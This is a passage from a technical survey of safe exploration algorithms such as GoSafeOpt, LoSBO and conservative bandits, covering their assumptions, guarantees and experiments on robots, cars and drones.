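StageOpt still uses some trials on parts of the edge that are irrelevant to finding the best action. Suppose setting 5 on the dial is known to earn at least 2.8, and setting 2 between 0.9 and 1.5. By the Lipschitz condition, setting 1 earns at most 2.5, so it cannot be the best. But setting 2 is still a possible expander, because a good result there could show that setting 1 is safe, so both SafeOpt and StageOpt may keep testing setting 2.

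GoOSE, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced, expands the safe set only where the task requires it. An ordinary algorithm that knows nothing about safety suggests an action:

- If GoOSE has already certified the action, the learner takes it.
- If not, the learner tries safe actions that could help to certify it.
- If even the most optimistic reading of the data no longer makes the action reachable, GoOSE rules it out and asks for another suggestion.

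In the dial example, a sensible algorithm would never suggest setting 1, so GoOSE would not spend trials on certifying it.

In the worst case, GoOSE needs about as many safety measurements as earlier methods, because the suggestions could require it to explore the whole reachable set. Turchetta and colleagues compared it with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random one-dimensional functions and 10 two-dimensional ones. GoOSE had lower average regret in both cases, with a larger advantage in two dimensions. There, the edge of a safe region is a curve instead of the two points it would be on a line, and much of that curve may be irrelevant to finding the best action.

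### Crossing a harmful gap

None of these changes lets the learner reach a safe area that is cut off from the seed. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) does so by using a fact that SafeOpt does not use, which is that a trial on a robot takes time and the learner can interrupt it. It alternates between two kinds of exploration.

During local exploration, the learner, like SafeOpt, tries only certified controllers. It also records every state the robot passes through, such as the position and speed of its arm. A controller that completed a trial safely is also safe to start from any state along the way, so each recorded state has a backup controller.

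During global exploration, the learner tries a controller that it has not certified and checks the robot's state at short intervals. The trial may continue only if some recorded state is close enough to the current one to satisfy

l ≥ L × (distance + J),

where l is the lower bound on the backup controller's safety value, L is a Lipschitz constant for changes in the state, and J is the furthest the robot can move before the next check. With l = 0.5, L = 2 and J = 0.05, the robot must be within 0.2 of the recorded state. If no recorded state is close enough, the learner switches to the backup controller with the largest remaining margin. If the trial finishes without a switch, the new controller is safe, and the learner can use it as the seed for another round of local exploration.

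GoSafeOpt needs stronger assumptions than SafeOpt. The robot's future must depend only on its current state and controller, and the designers must know how far it can move between checks. Safety must also depend on the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance from a wall, rather than a total that builds up over time. Under these assumptions, Sukhija and colleagues prove that all trials are safe with high probability. GoSafeOpt finds a nearly optimal controller if exploration ever makes the region containing the best controller reachable.

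Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm, first in a simulated reaching task with 20 runs of 200 trials. SafeOpt stayed in its starting region and barely improved on its first controller. GoSafeOpt reached a separate safe region and came very close to the best controller found by a search of the whole grid. It was safe in 99.9% of trials, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. Its failures happened during local exploration in the new region, so Sukhija and colleagues suggest that SafeOpt might have had similar failures if it had started there. On the real arm, which had to follow a path near a wall, GoSafeOpt had no failures in three runs of 50 trials and found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt did.

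An earlier algorithm, *GoSafe* (2021), also interrupted trials, but it had to actively explore the robot's possible states. Sukhija and colleagues say this becomes impractical with more than about three state variables, and the arm in their tests had six. Neither algorithm would help with a drug that a patient cannot stop absorbing once it is in the body, because there is no backup to switch to.

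Data from elsewhere can also provide a seed on the far side of a gap. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) applies this approach to mobile phone antennas, where testing one setting can take up to a day. Before tuning an antenna, the algorithm finds the most similar antenna in the network and adds some of that antenna's data to the model. In one simulated example, this gave the learner three separate safe regions from the start. Because the added data come from a different antenna, the learner's safety depends on how similar the two antennas actually are.

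### Choosing the most informative trial

SafeOpt chooses the most uncertain action on its lists, but a trial there may reveal little about whether other actions are safe. The method of Bottero and colleagues, published in its final form in 2026, measures that information directly. For an uncertified action z, let p be the probability, according to the Gaussian process, that z is unsafe. The uncertainty about z, in bits, is

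H(z) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(z) is 1 when p is 50% and 0.08 when p is 1%. For each safe action x, the learner calculates how much trying x would reduce H(z), averaged over the possible results. It also calculates how much trying x would reveal about the highest reward in the safe set. It then takes the safe action with the largest value on either measure.

The method doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. It also doesn't need a grid, because the learner can search over continuous values of x and z. That search has twice as many dimensions as the original problem, so Bottero and colleagues restrict it to randomly chosen lines when there are many parameters. Their proofs that the learner eventually finds the reachable set and the best action in it apply only when the list of actions is finite.

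On 50 pairs of random functions in two dimensions, the method did about as well as SafeOpt. A version that chose actions only for information about the highest reward did as well as the others when the same function measured reward and safety, but very badly when the two were measured by unrelated functions. Nothing then led it to explore the edge of the safe set.

The information-based method had a clear advantage when some parts of the space were noisier than others. Bottero and colleagues built a test with two equally good peaks, one in a quiet half of the space and one in a noisy half. Methods like SafeOpt sampled both halves about equally because they ignore noise when choosing a trial, and they expanded the safe set more slowly. The information-based method accounts for how much a noisy trial can reveal, and it found better actions in the same number of trials in both four and six dimensions.

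## What happens when the confidence bound is wrong

SafeOpt's safety guarantee depends on numbers the designers enter before the first trial: the multiplier, the kernel settings, the noise level, a limit on the function's RKHS norm and the Lipschitz constant. If one of these numbers is wrong, the learner still computes intervals and a safe set that look no different from correct ones.

### The multiplier in the proof and the multiplier in use

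The original proof by Sui and colleagues needs a multiplier of at least √(300γ ln³(t/d)), where γ is the information gain, t is the round and d is the allowed failure probability. For γ = 1, t = 10 and d = 0.05, this minimum is about 211.

This makes the intervals too wide to be useful. Suppose the model starts with a standard deviation of 1 for every action, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and one action's average reward is 1 above the threshold. With a multiplier of 2, a single trial of that action puts its lower bound above the threshold, but with a multiplier of 211, the learner would need about 450 trials, even if the multiplier stopped growing.

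Designers usually choose 2 or 3 instead. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) infer that the original SafeOpt experiments also relied on some rule of thumb, and they know of no earlier implementation that used a proven bound. The safety theorem does not cover any of these implementations.

### A valid multiplier that the learner can compute

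Fiedler and colleagues' Real-β-SafeOpt is the original SafeOpt with a much smaller multiplier, which they derive from a doctoral thesis published in 2012. When the assumed noise variance is 1, the multiplier is

β = B + R√(ln det(I + K) − 2 ln d),

where B is the limit on the RKHS norm, R is the noise level and K is the matrix of covariances among the points tried so far. The determinant grows quickly if the learner tries very different actions and slowly if it repeats one. With ten trials of a single action, B = 2, R = 1 and d = 0.05, the multiplier is 4.9, where the original formula gives more than 200.

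This repair makes the guarantee usable but keeps all its assumptions. The learner can compute the determinant, while the designers still have to supply R and B.

### How often invalid intervals cause harm

Fiedler and colleagues tested a multiplier of 2 with every other setting correct. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy observations, fitted a Gaussian process, and checked whether the intervals contained the whole function. On average, the intervals failed in 27% of the data sets. The failure rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

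A confidence interval can fail without causing harm, for example where the reward is far above the safety threshold. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran the algorithms, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, and counted the runs with a safety violation. The table gives the results for SafeOpt with a multiplier of 2 and for Real-β-SafeOpt with three values of B and a permitted failure probability of 1%. "Final performance" is how far the recommended action's reward lies along the range from the safety threshold to the highest reward.

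| Setting | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5, too low | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10, correct | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| B = 20, too high | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

Fiedler and colleagues singled out the worst function, which is fair because the guarantee is meant to hold for every function that satisfies the assumptions. In the row for B = 2.5, the average violation rate is 0.86%, within the permitted 1%, so a designer who looked only at averages would miss that more than one run in eight was unsafe on one function.

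The table also shows why designers are tempted to use a multiplier of 2. With the correct norm, the learner made no unsafe choice in a million runs, but in almost a third of them it could not start exploring. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as people use it in practice, produces cautious behavior but does not guarantee safety. That may be enough for a robot that can survive a few crashes.

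### Why designers cannot look up the norm

If a function is a weighted sum of kernel functions, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), its RKHS norm is the square root of Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). A real reward function is not given in this form. Engineers may know its range or how fast it can change, but the norm also depends on the kernel.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives exact norms for some simple functions on the interval from −1 to 1, under three standard kernels, each assuming a smoother function than the last. The wave sin(2πx) has a norm of 4.5 under the first kernel, 21 under the second and 65 under the third. The V-shaped function |x| has a norm of 1.5 under the first kernel and, because of its corner, an infinite norm under the other two. Knowing that |x| never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance would not be enough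 to determine its norm under any of the three kernels.

Experiments can show that an assumed limit on the norm is too low, but not that it is high enough. The true function's norm is at least as large as the smallest norm among all functions that pass through a finite set of exact results. But the true function could also have a narrow spike between two tried points, which would raise its norm without changing any of the results. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper limit.

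Designers also cannot simply choose a very large B. Doubling B in the experiment more than doubled the share of runs that never got started, and nobody can tell what counts as large without some idea of the true norm.

### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues' other repair removes the norm from the safety rule altogether. Their algorithm LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After the learner tries x and observes the reward y, it adds x′ to the safe set if

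y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. This is SafeOpt's rule with y − E as the lower bound at x, which is valid because the noise cannot exceed E. If L, E and the starting actions are right, every choice is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process now only helps the learner choose among safe actions, so designers can adjust its multiplier freely.

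In the same experiment, LoSBO had no violations, failed to get started in only 0.018% of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.9%. But LoSBO had been given a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope, so the experiment doesn't test how easily designers can find a correct constant. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the learner eventually finds the best reachable action. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly in some contrived cases, though they never observed one.

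A Lipschitz constant that is too low is dangerous. On the dial from the earlier SafeOpt example, the reward changes by at most 1 per setting, and settings 0, 9 and 10 are harmful. Suppose E = 0.1 and the learner observes a reward of 3.0 at setting 5.

- With the correct L = 1, the rule certifies settings up to 2.9 away, which are settings 3 to 7. All of them are safe.
- With L = 0.5, it certifies settings up to 5.8 away, which are settings 0 to 10. For setting 9, it computes a reward of at least 2.9 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.9, but the true reward is −0.6.

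Halving L doubles the distance over which one good result certifies other actions. With three parameters to tune, this makes the certified volume eight times as large.

Safe trials can sometimes expose the error. If the learner then tried setting 7 and observed 1.4, the true reward would have fallen by at least 1.4 over two settings, which is impossible if L is 0.5. But the function may be steepest just outside the area the learner has tried, so data can be used to refute a Lipschitz constant but not to confirm it, as with the norm. L has the advantage of a physical meaning, so engineers can estimate it from a simulator or from how sensitive a machine is to its settings, and debate whether the estimate is reasonable.

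Choosing the noise limit E also takes judgment, because normally distributed noise has no maximum and no finite E covers it completely. Even with a correct E, a safe action close to the threshold can produce an observed reward below it and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E where these false alarms are a serious problem.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* describes the first use of this approach on a real machine. The learner tuned the steering controller of an Opel Astra on a closed test track, at about 55 km/h on the straights. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path and turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second after a simulated sideways shift of 1 metre, which would reveal an unstable controller. Without violating either limit, the learner improved performance by 70% in 15 rounds with one parameter,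 and by a further 28% in 13 more rounds with three parameters.

The engineers set the Lipschitz constants using expert knowledge and simulations. For the turning limit, they used 1.5 on the car, half the value of 3 in their simulation study. They may have had good reasons, but 28 rounds without a violation do little to confirm the lower value, since even with a 10% chance of violation per round, about 1 in 20 such runs would have none. Faults in the communication protocol also gave the learner some false measurements. No harm resulted, but a measurement that was too favorable by more than E could have led the learner to certify an unsafe setting. In the simulations, a version of SafeOpt for several constraints had no violations either, so the study does not show that LoSBO is safer in this task.

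Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid of possible actions. Fiedler and colleagues also offer a variant that instead searches inside the balls that the safety rule certifies around each tried point. They tested this variant with up to ten parameters, but on the larger problems they compared it only with random search.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, still use the norm but estimate it during the run. In each round, their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the results so far, allowing for noise. It computes each function's norm and uses one of the largest as B. A neural network makes a separate estimate, which can only raise B and so make the algorithm more cautious.

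The theorem specifies how many of the largest norms the algorithm may discard. With 89 random functions, for example, it can discard the largest norm and use the second largest as B. The designers can then be 99.9% confident that the probability of the true norm exceeding B is at most 10%.

This result assumes that the norm of the real reward function is drawn at random from the same distribution as the norms of the simulated functions. The designers set that distribution when they choose how many kernel terms to add and how large the coefficients can be. They are therefore guessing a distribution instead of a single number, and they cannot check that guess with only one real function. If the guess is wrong, the learner underestimates the danger in two ways, because this algorithm uses B both to set the width of its intervals and in place of a Lipschitz constant.

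Tokmak and colleagues report that their algorithm performs better and more safely than SafeOpt run with a guessed norm, both in robot simulations and on a real inverted pendulum. They also estimate separate norms for different regions, an idea from their earlier algorithm, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024). If the reward is irregular in only one region, the learner can use a smaller norm and explore faster everywhere else.

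Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without assuming that the reward function is random. They fit the simplest function through its exact values on increasingly fine grids, and the norm of the fitted function rises towards the true norm. If the true function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, superconvergence theory describes how fast the remaining gap shrinks. The algorithm fits a curve to the rising norms and extrapolates to an infinitely fine grid.

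In the 16 test cases with a known finite norm, the estimate designed to give an upper limit came within 0.6% of the true value. It was too low only once, by less than 0.002%. The assumption of extra smoothness is also partly checkable, because the fitted norms grow without limit if the true norm is infinite.

However, the method needs exact values on a dense grid, all of which must be safe to obtain. This suits engineers who want to replace a slow control program with a fast approximation, because they can run the slow program on a computer as often as they like. It does not yet help a learner that explores a real machine, because a learner that could safely test a dense grid of actions would not need SafeOpt.

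*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* replaces the norm with the assumption that the reward function is a random draw from a model that the designers can sample. The algorithm draws many functions from this model, adjusts them to fit the data, and uses their highest and lowest values as its bounds. The model can include functions with sudden jumps, which a Lipschitz condition rules out. In one example with 1,000 actions, the simplest rule for setting the number of sampled functions required 21,338, while a refined rule needed 674 in its final round.

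Designers can inspect the sampled functions and judge whether they look realistic, which is easier than judging a norm. But the safety guarantee applies to each round separately. The experiments allowed a 10% failure probability per round, so after ten rounds the union bound guarantees nothing about the whole run. The learner still completed 20 rounds on a real pendulum without a violation.

### Wrong kernel settings and unexpected noise

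Even with a correct norm, the learner's confidence bounds can be too narrow if its kernel's length scale (l in the kernel formula given earlier) is too long. Suppose the true length scale is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the learner has tried one action. At a distance of 1 from that action, the standard deviation should be 0.80. If the designers set the length scale to 4, the learner computes 0.26 and may certify actions based on too little data.

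Fiedler and colleagues tested Real-β-SafeOpt with a length scale four times too long. They report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs, but only 943 in 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures conflict, because the worst function's rate cannot be below the average, but both are far above the permitted 1%. A length scale five times too short made both Real-β-SafeOpt and LoSBO perform worse, while the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale had little effect on performance. None of these errors can make LoSBO unsafe, because its safety rule does not use the kernel.

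Engineers often refit the length scale as data arrive. In SafeOpt, this changes the safety rule during the run, and *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* cites two earlier studies in which refitting led to safety violations.

The noise may also fail to be subgaussian, or vary between actions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaces the subgaussian assumption with a noise model that the designers can sample. In each round, the algorithm draws simulated noise values and uses the largest as its limit on the noise. With one reward function and the paper's settings, it needs 71 draws in the first round and 158 in the hundredth. The multiplier combines the limits from all rounds, so it can grow roughly in proportion to √t.

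In the paper's example with extreme, uneven noise, the new method stayed safe while a standard algorithm did not. But the standard algorithm was set for a noise level of 0.00001, and the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.22 where the action equals 1. Almost any method would fail with its noise level set that far off, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of extreme values alone. The new method also completed 200 rounds on a simulated robot arm without a violation, but it still needs a known RKHS norm.

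Designers can partly check a noise model by repeating a known safe action many times and measuring the scatter. This does not reveal how noisy untried actions are, and it can miss very rare extremes.

### Failures on hardware and changing conditions

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a September 2026 review, covers 110 papers that tuned parameters on real hardware. It notes that the field lacks standard benchmark problems and systematic evaluations, which makes it hard to combine individual reports of failures into an overall rate. Besides the accelerator shutdowns described earlier, one known case is the autonomous race car in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, where some violations occurred even though the learner tuned only one parameter.

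Hardware also wears out and its tasks change, so an action that was safe last week may be unsafe today. But SafeOpt treats old and new results as equally informative. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, tested this with a small drone. The learner tuned four numbers in the drone's position controller, using a multiplier of 2. Partway through each run, the experimenters weakened a lower-level controller that keeps the drone stable.

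They compared three learners. The first ran SafeOpt for a limited number of rounds and then kept the best controller it had found. The second explored with SafeOpt throughout. The third, called ETSO, compared each flight's result with the model's prediction. If the difference was too large, it switched to a backup controller, discarded all its old data except the latest result, and started exploring again.

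In simulation, the experimenters reduced the lower-level controller to 65% strength. The learner that continued exploring crashed in all 50 runs, and the other two never did. On the real drone, with the controller reduced to 40%, the two SafeOpt learners each crashed in 2 of 10 runs and ETSO in none. Ten runs are too few to establish a difference between 20% and zero, so the simulation is the stronger evidence that old data can make exploration dangerous.

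ETSO's threshold for detecting a change also departs from the theory. The proven threshold widens over time and could cause the learner to miss changes late in a run, so Holzapfel and colleagues scaled it down. Their safety argument assumes that the learner detects every change that matters, that the backup controller is safe under all conditions, and that the controller in use when a change occurs does not cause a crash. Engineers can test the backup controller in the conditions they foresee, but they cannot test whether the drone will survive the flight in which an unforeseen change first appears.

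## Using a safe default to pay for exploration

SafeOpt applies its safety threshold to each trial separately, so one trial below the threshold counts as a failure however well the others went. A conservative bandit algorithm applies its constraint to the running total of rewards instead. It can therefore try actions that may turn out badly, as long as the rewards it has already collected from a known default action can offset a poor result.

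### Earning and spending a budget

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns money from clicks on its website. The manager suspects that other page designs would earn more, but the company cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point.

Let r₀ be the default's average reward per round and a the fraction that the company can give up. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

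total average reward of the actions taken so far ≥ (1 − a) · r₀ · t.

The learner's budget is the amount by which the left side of the inequality exceeds the right. Each default round adds a · r₀ to the budget, and each round that earns nothing subtracts (1 − a) · r₀.

Suppose r₀ = 0.5 and a = 0.1. A default round then adds 0.05 to the budget, and a round that earns nothing subtracts 0.45. After 100 default rounds the budget is 5, enough for 11 rounds that earn nothing. After those 111 rounds, the learner has earned 50 and the requirement is 49.95. A twelfth round that earns nothing would raise the requirement to 50.4 and break the constraint. An action that earns 0.4 subtracts only 0.05 per round, so the same budget would allow 100 rounds of it.

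The learner does not know what an untried action earns, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, plans for the worst plausible case:

1. It finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound, as an ordinary optimistic algorithm would.
2. It adds up the lower confidence bounds of all the actions it has taken so far, plus that of the new one.
3. If the sum meets the requirement, it takes the new action. Otherwise it takes the default.

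The learner recomputes these bounds in every round, so it can reduce the loss it counted for earlier trials and use the difference for more exploration. While an action's lower bound is 0, the learner counts each trial of it as a loss of 0.45. If the lower bound later rises to 0.3, the learner counts each past trial as a loss of 0.15.

This credit can take a long time to arrive. With the paper's simplest confidence radius, four alternatives, a noise level of 1 and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, an action with a true mean reward of 0.6 typically has a lower bound of 0 for about its first 140 trials. The learner needs nearly 1,300 default rounds to offset those trials.

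### The price of the constraint

With K alternatives and T rounds, Conservative UCB has regret of order

√(KT) + K / (a · r₀),

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the regret of an ordinary optimistic algorithm, and the second is the extra cost of the constraint. With four alternatives, a million rounds and the values above, the terms are 2,000 and 80. Tightening a from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the second term to 8,000. If a is as small as 1/T, the default earns a budget of only r₀ over the whole run, which pays for about one bad round.

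Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler algorithm, BudgetFirst, which plays the default until the budget covers the worst regret an ordinary algorithm could have, and then runs that algorithm. Its regret bound multiplies the main term by 1/(a · r₀) instead of adding a separate term, which gives 40,000 in the same example. Alternating between building up the budget and exploring therefore gives a much lower bound than building up the whole budget first. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the added term in the worst case, even if it has to meet the constraint only at the end of the run.

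*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to problems with inputs. It describes each action in each situation by n numbers, called features, and assumes that the average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. One observation therefore helps estimate the reward of every action with similar features. The learner keeps a set of plausible weights and takes the optimistic action only if the total reward would meet the requirement even under the worst weights in the set.

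In their model, the number of default rounds stays below a limit that does not depend on T but rises as *a* shrinks. The budget's allowance grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the uncertainty about the total reward grows only about as fast as the square root of that number. After enough rounds, the allowance always covers the uncertainty and the learner no longer needs the default.

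Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 actions with four features, using the tenth-best action as the default. Over the first 1,000 rounds, their algorithm never broke the constraint, while an ordinary optimistic one broke it in a significant share of rounds. Their algorithm did no better than the default at first, then caught up with the optimistic one. The default was already better than 90 of the alternatives, so careless exploration lost an unusual amount of reward relative to it in this test.

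### Safety in every round

A budget permits very bad individual rounds. With r₀ = 0.5 and a = 0.1, nine default rounds allow one round with zero reward. That may be acceptable for a website, but if each round is a patient, good results for the first nine don't help the tenth.

The alternative is a limit on each round, so good results in other rounds cannot make up for a bad one. Papers use the word "conservative" for both kinds of limit. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), every round must earn at least (1 − a) times the default's reward. With the same numbers, the learner could never take an action that earns less than 0.45.

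Safe linear bandits are the standard model for limits of this kind. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) gives an early version. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024), each action has an average reward and an average cost, both between 0 and 1 and both linear in the action's features. The learner must keep the average cost of every action it takes at or below a limit τ. It knows one safe action with reward r₀ and cost c₀ < τ. The difference τ − c₀ is the slack.

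Suppose an action is a list of drug doses, the cost measures side effects, and the safe action is the current treatment. The learner wants to try a new combination, but its worst plausible cost is above the limit. It can move part of the way from the current doses to the new ones. Because costs are linear, a mixture that puts weight w on the new combination has a worst plausible cost of

(1 − w) · c₀ + w · (worst plausible cost of the new combination).

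Setting this equal to τ gives the largest weight the learner can use:

w = (τ − c₀) / (worst plausible cost − c₀).

Suppose the cost limit τ is 0.5, the safe default's cost c₀ is 0.3, and the new combination's worst plausible cost is 0.9. The learner can then give the new combination a weight w of 0.2/0.6, or one third. If the results lower the worst plausible cost to 0.7, w rises to one half, and at 0.5 the learner can use the new combination in full.

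The method works only if actions can be mixed. It cannot work for unrelated drugs when each patient gets exactly one, because results from the safe drug give no information about the others, and the first trial of another drug might exceed the limit. The method also assumes that side effects increase linearly with dose. If they jump above a certain dose, results from weak mixtures will make the full combination look safer than it is.

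### How slack limits learning

Slack matters because the learner learns little from a weak mixture. When it puts weight w on the new combination, the combination's effect on the observed cost is multiplied by w but the noise stays the same, so the learner needs about 1/w² rounds to learn as much as it would from one full trial. This problem does not arise in the model of Dragazis and Pacchiano described earlier, because there the noise shrinks with the dose.

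Cautious estimates of cost can also exclude the best action for a long time. Pacchiano and colleagues compensate by widening the confidence bounds on reward by a factor of 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀). The wider bounds make a permitted mixture look at least as good as the best safe action really is, so the learner keeps testing mixtures instead of settling for the safe action. They prove that regret is then at most of order

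(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · n√T,

apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of features. They also prove that any algorithm has, on some problem, a regret of at least the larger of n√T/(8e²) and (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²).

The table applies these formulas to a million rounds with five features, r₀ = 0.5, τ = 0.5 and a worst plausible cost of 0.9. The upper bounds leave out constants and logarithms.

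| Slack | Largest weight at the start | Rounds that equal one full trial | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 9 | 17,500 | 85 |
| 0.02 | 1/21 | 441 | 130,000 | 85 |
| 0.005 | 1/81 | 6,561 | 505,000 | 950 |

A learner that always took the safe action would lose at most 500,000 over the same run, so the upper bound is uninformative at a slack of 0.005. As slack goes to zero, so does the largest weight, and the learner can hardly leave the safe action. Pacchiano and colleagues show that if slack is as small as about 1/√T and r₀ is at most 1/2, worst-case regret grows at least linearly in T. The gap between the two bounds is large, and nobody has yet determined how much of the regret in the upper bound is unavoidable.

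Designers can therefore make a learner faster by choosing a safer default, even if its reward is somewhat lower. In the last row of the table, a default with a slack of 0.2 and a reward of 0.4 would reduce the upper bound from 505,000 to 20,000.

The Gaussian process method of Amani and colleagues depends on another kind of slack, a safety margin ε. Its learner first takes random actions from the seed set, then acts optimistically among the actions it has certified as safe. The regret bound compares the learner with the best action that clears the safety threshold by ε. The first phase must be long enough to certify that action, which requires the learner's standard deviation there to fall to ε divided by twice the confidence multiplier. With ε = 0.1 and a multiplier of 5, the standard deviation must fall to 0.01. Halving ε requires roughly four times as much data.

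### Excluding violations or keeping them few

With high probability, Pacchiano and colleagues' method takes no action during the whole run whose average cost is above the limit. Other methods give up some of this protection, either to learn faster or to avoid needing a known safe action.

Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, offer both kinds of guarantee. Thompson sampling is an alternative to optimism in which the learner adds random noise to its estimates and takes whichever action looks best under the altered estimates. The noise makes it try uncertain actions from time to time. Their three versions differ in what the designers must know:

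- **S-COLTS** needs a known safe action. It picks a promising action, then moves it towards the safe one until the worst plausible cost meets the limit. With high probability it has no violations, and its regret is of order √(n³T) times 1 + gap/slack, where the gap is the safe action's shortfall in reward.
- **E-COLTS** needs only the assurance that some action with positive slack exists. Its violations add up to at most order √(n³T).
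- **R-COLTS** needs only the assurance that some action meets the limits. Its violations and its regret are both at most of order √(n³T), whatever the slack.

R-COLTS avoids the slack penalty because it is allowed to exceed the limit while it learns. With five features and a million rounds, its total excess could be about 11,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. That could mean an excess of 0.011 in every round or 0.5 in 22,000 rounds. The average excess per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, but the total does not. The main practical advance is speed, because all three new versions solve ordinary linear programs, while earlier methods that limited violations without preventing them had to solve problems for which no efficient algorithm is known.

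*An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) limits the running total of a constrained quantity, such as spending, so low rounds can offset high ones. The total may exceed its limit early on, by an amount that does not grow with the time horizon, but the learner has made up for the excess after a certain round. This is acceptable for an advertising budget but not for a limit on injuries.

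Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, set a limit for each episode, the period between two resets of the environment. Their example is a drone, which can briefly use a lot of energy as long as it does not empty its battery. A limit on every step would forbid the burst unnecessarily.

The learner starts with a policy that its designers know to be safe by a known margin, called the slack. Even this policy fails the cautious safety test at first, because the learner estimates safety from its own data and has little data on the policy. The learner therefore runs the safe policy whenever its uncertainty about that policy's safety exceeds half the slack. It needs to do this only about ln(K)/slack² times in K episodes, up to factors that depend on the size of the problem. After that, some mixture of the safe policy and the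 best policy always passes the test, so the learner can try something better than the safe policy alone.

With high probability, every policy the learner runs meets the limit on average, so this method also excludes violations. It is the first to do so efficiently in environments with very many states, if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Its regret bound is of order √(n⁵H⁸K)/slack plus a term of order 1/slack², where n is the number of features, H the number of steps per episode and K the number of episodes. With five features, ten steps and a slack of 1, the first term is about 559,000 · √K. A learner cannot lose more than 10 per episode, so the bound is informative only after about three billion episodes.

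### Average results and actual results

All these guarantees concern averages, as SafeOpt's does, so a round does not count as a violation if only noise pushes its cost over the limit.

Random choice weakens the guarantee further. For unrelated drugs that cannot be mixed, Pacchiano and colleagues offer a version that chooses at random and meets the limit on average over its choices. With a weight of one third, it gives the uncertain drug to one patient in three. Each of those patients may face an average cost of 0.9, although the average across the random choice is within the limit.

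Dragazis and Pacchiano set the limit on the cost that actually occurs. In each round, it must stay at or below τ with probability at least 1 − d. They meet this requirement with any dose for which

g · (c + s√(2 ln(1/d))) ≤ τ,

where g is the share of the full effect that the dose produces, c is the average cost of a full dose and s is the noise level. With τ = 1, c = 1 and s = 1, a limit on average cost would permit a full dose. The limit on actual cost permits 29% of the full effect at d = 5%, and 21% at d = 0.1%.

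The probability d applies to each round separately, so this method makes violations rare but does not rule them out. At d = 0.1%, designers can expect up to about 10 violations over 10,000 rounds. For a 95% chance of no violations in the whole run, they can set d to 5% divided by 10,000. This reduces the permitted effect only to 17%, because the dose depends on the logarithm of d. But the calculation assumes subgaussian noise, and that assumption is hardest to check for very rare events.

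In tests at ten cost limits, the new method exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limits only the average cost. A test with real battery data is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to part of the data and treated that model as the truth.

Their regret bound is of order n√T, with an additional factor proportional to 1/τ. It does not depend on d, but the extra safety still reduces reward. The bound leaves out this loss because it compares the learner with the best policy under the same strict limit, and both give up reward by using smaller doses.

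Noise causes the same problem for budgets. Suppose the default's rewards are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. After 100 rounds of using only the default, the requirement is 45 and the expected total is 50, but there is a 31% chance that the company has earned less than 45. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that covering this randomness would take an extra allowance of order √t, which loosens the constraint over time. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains the rewards that the learner actually receives, but it assumes that the default gives the same known reward every time.

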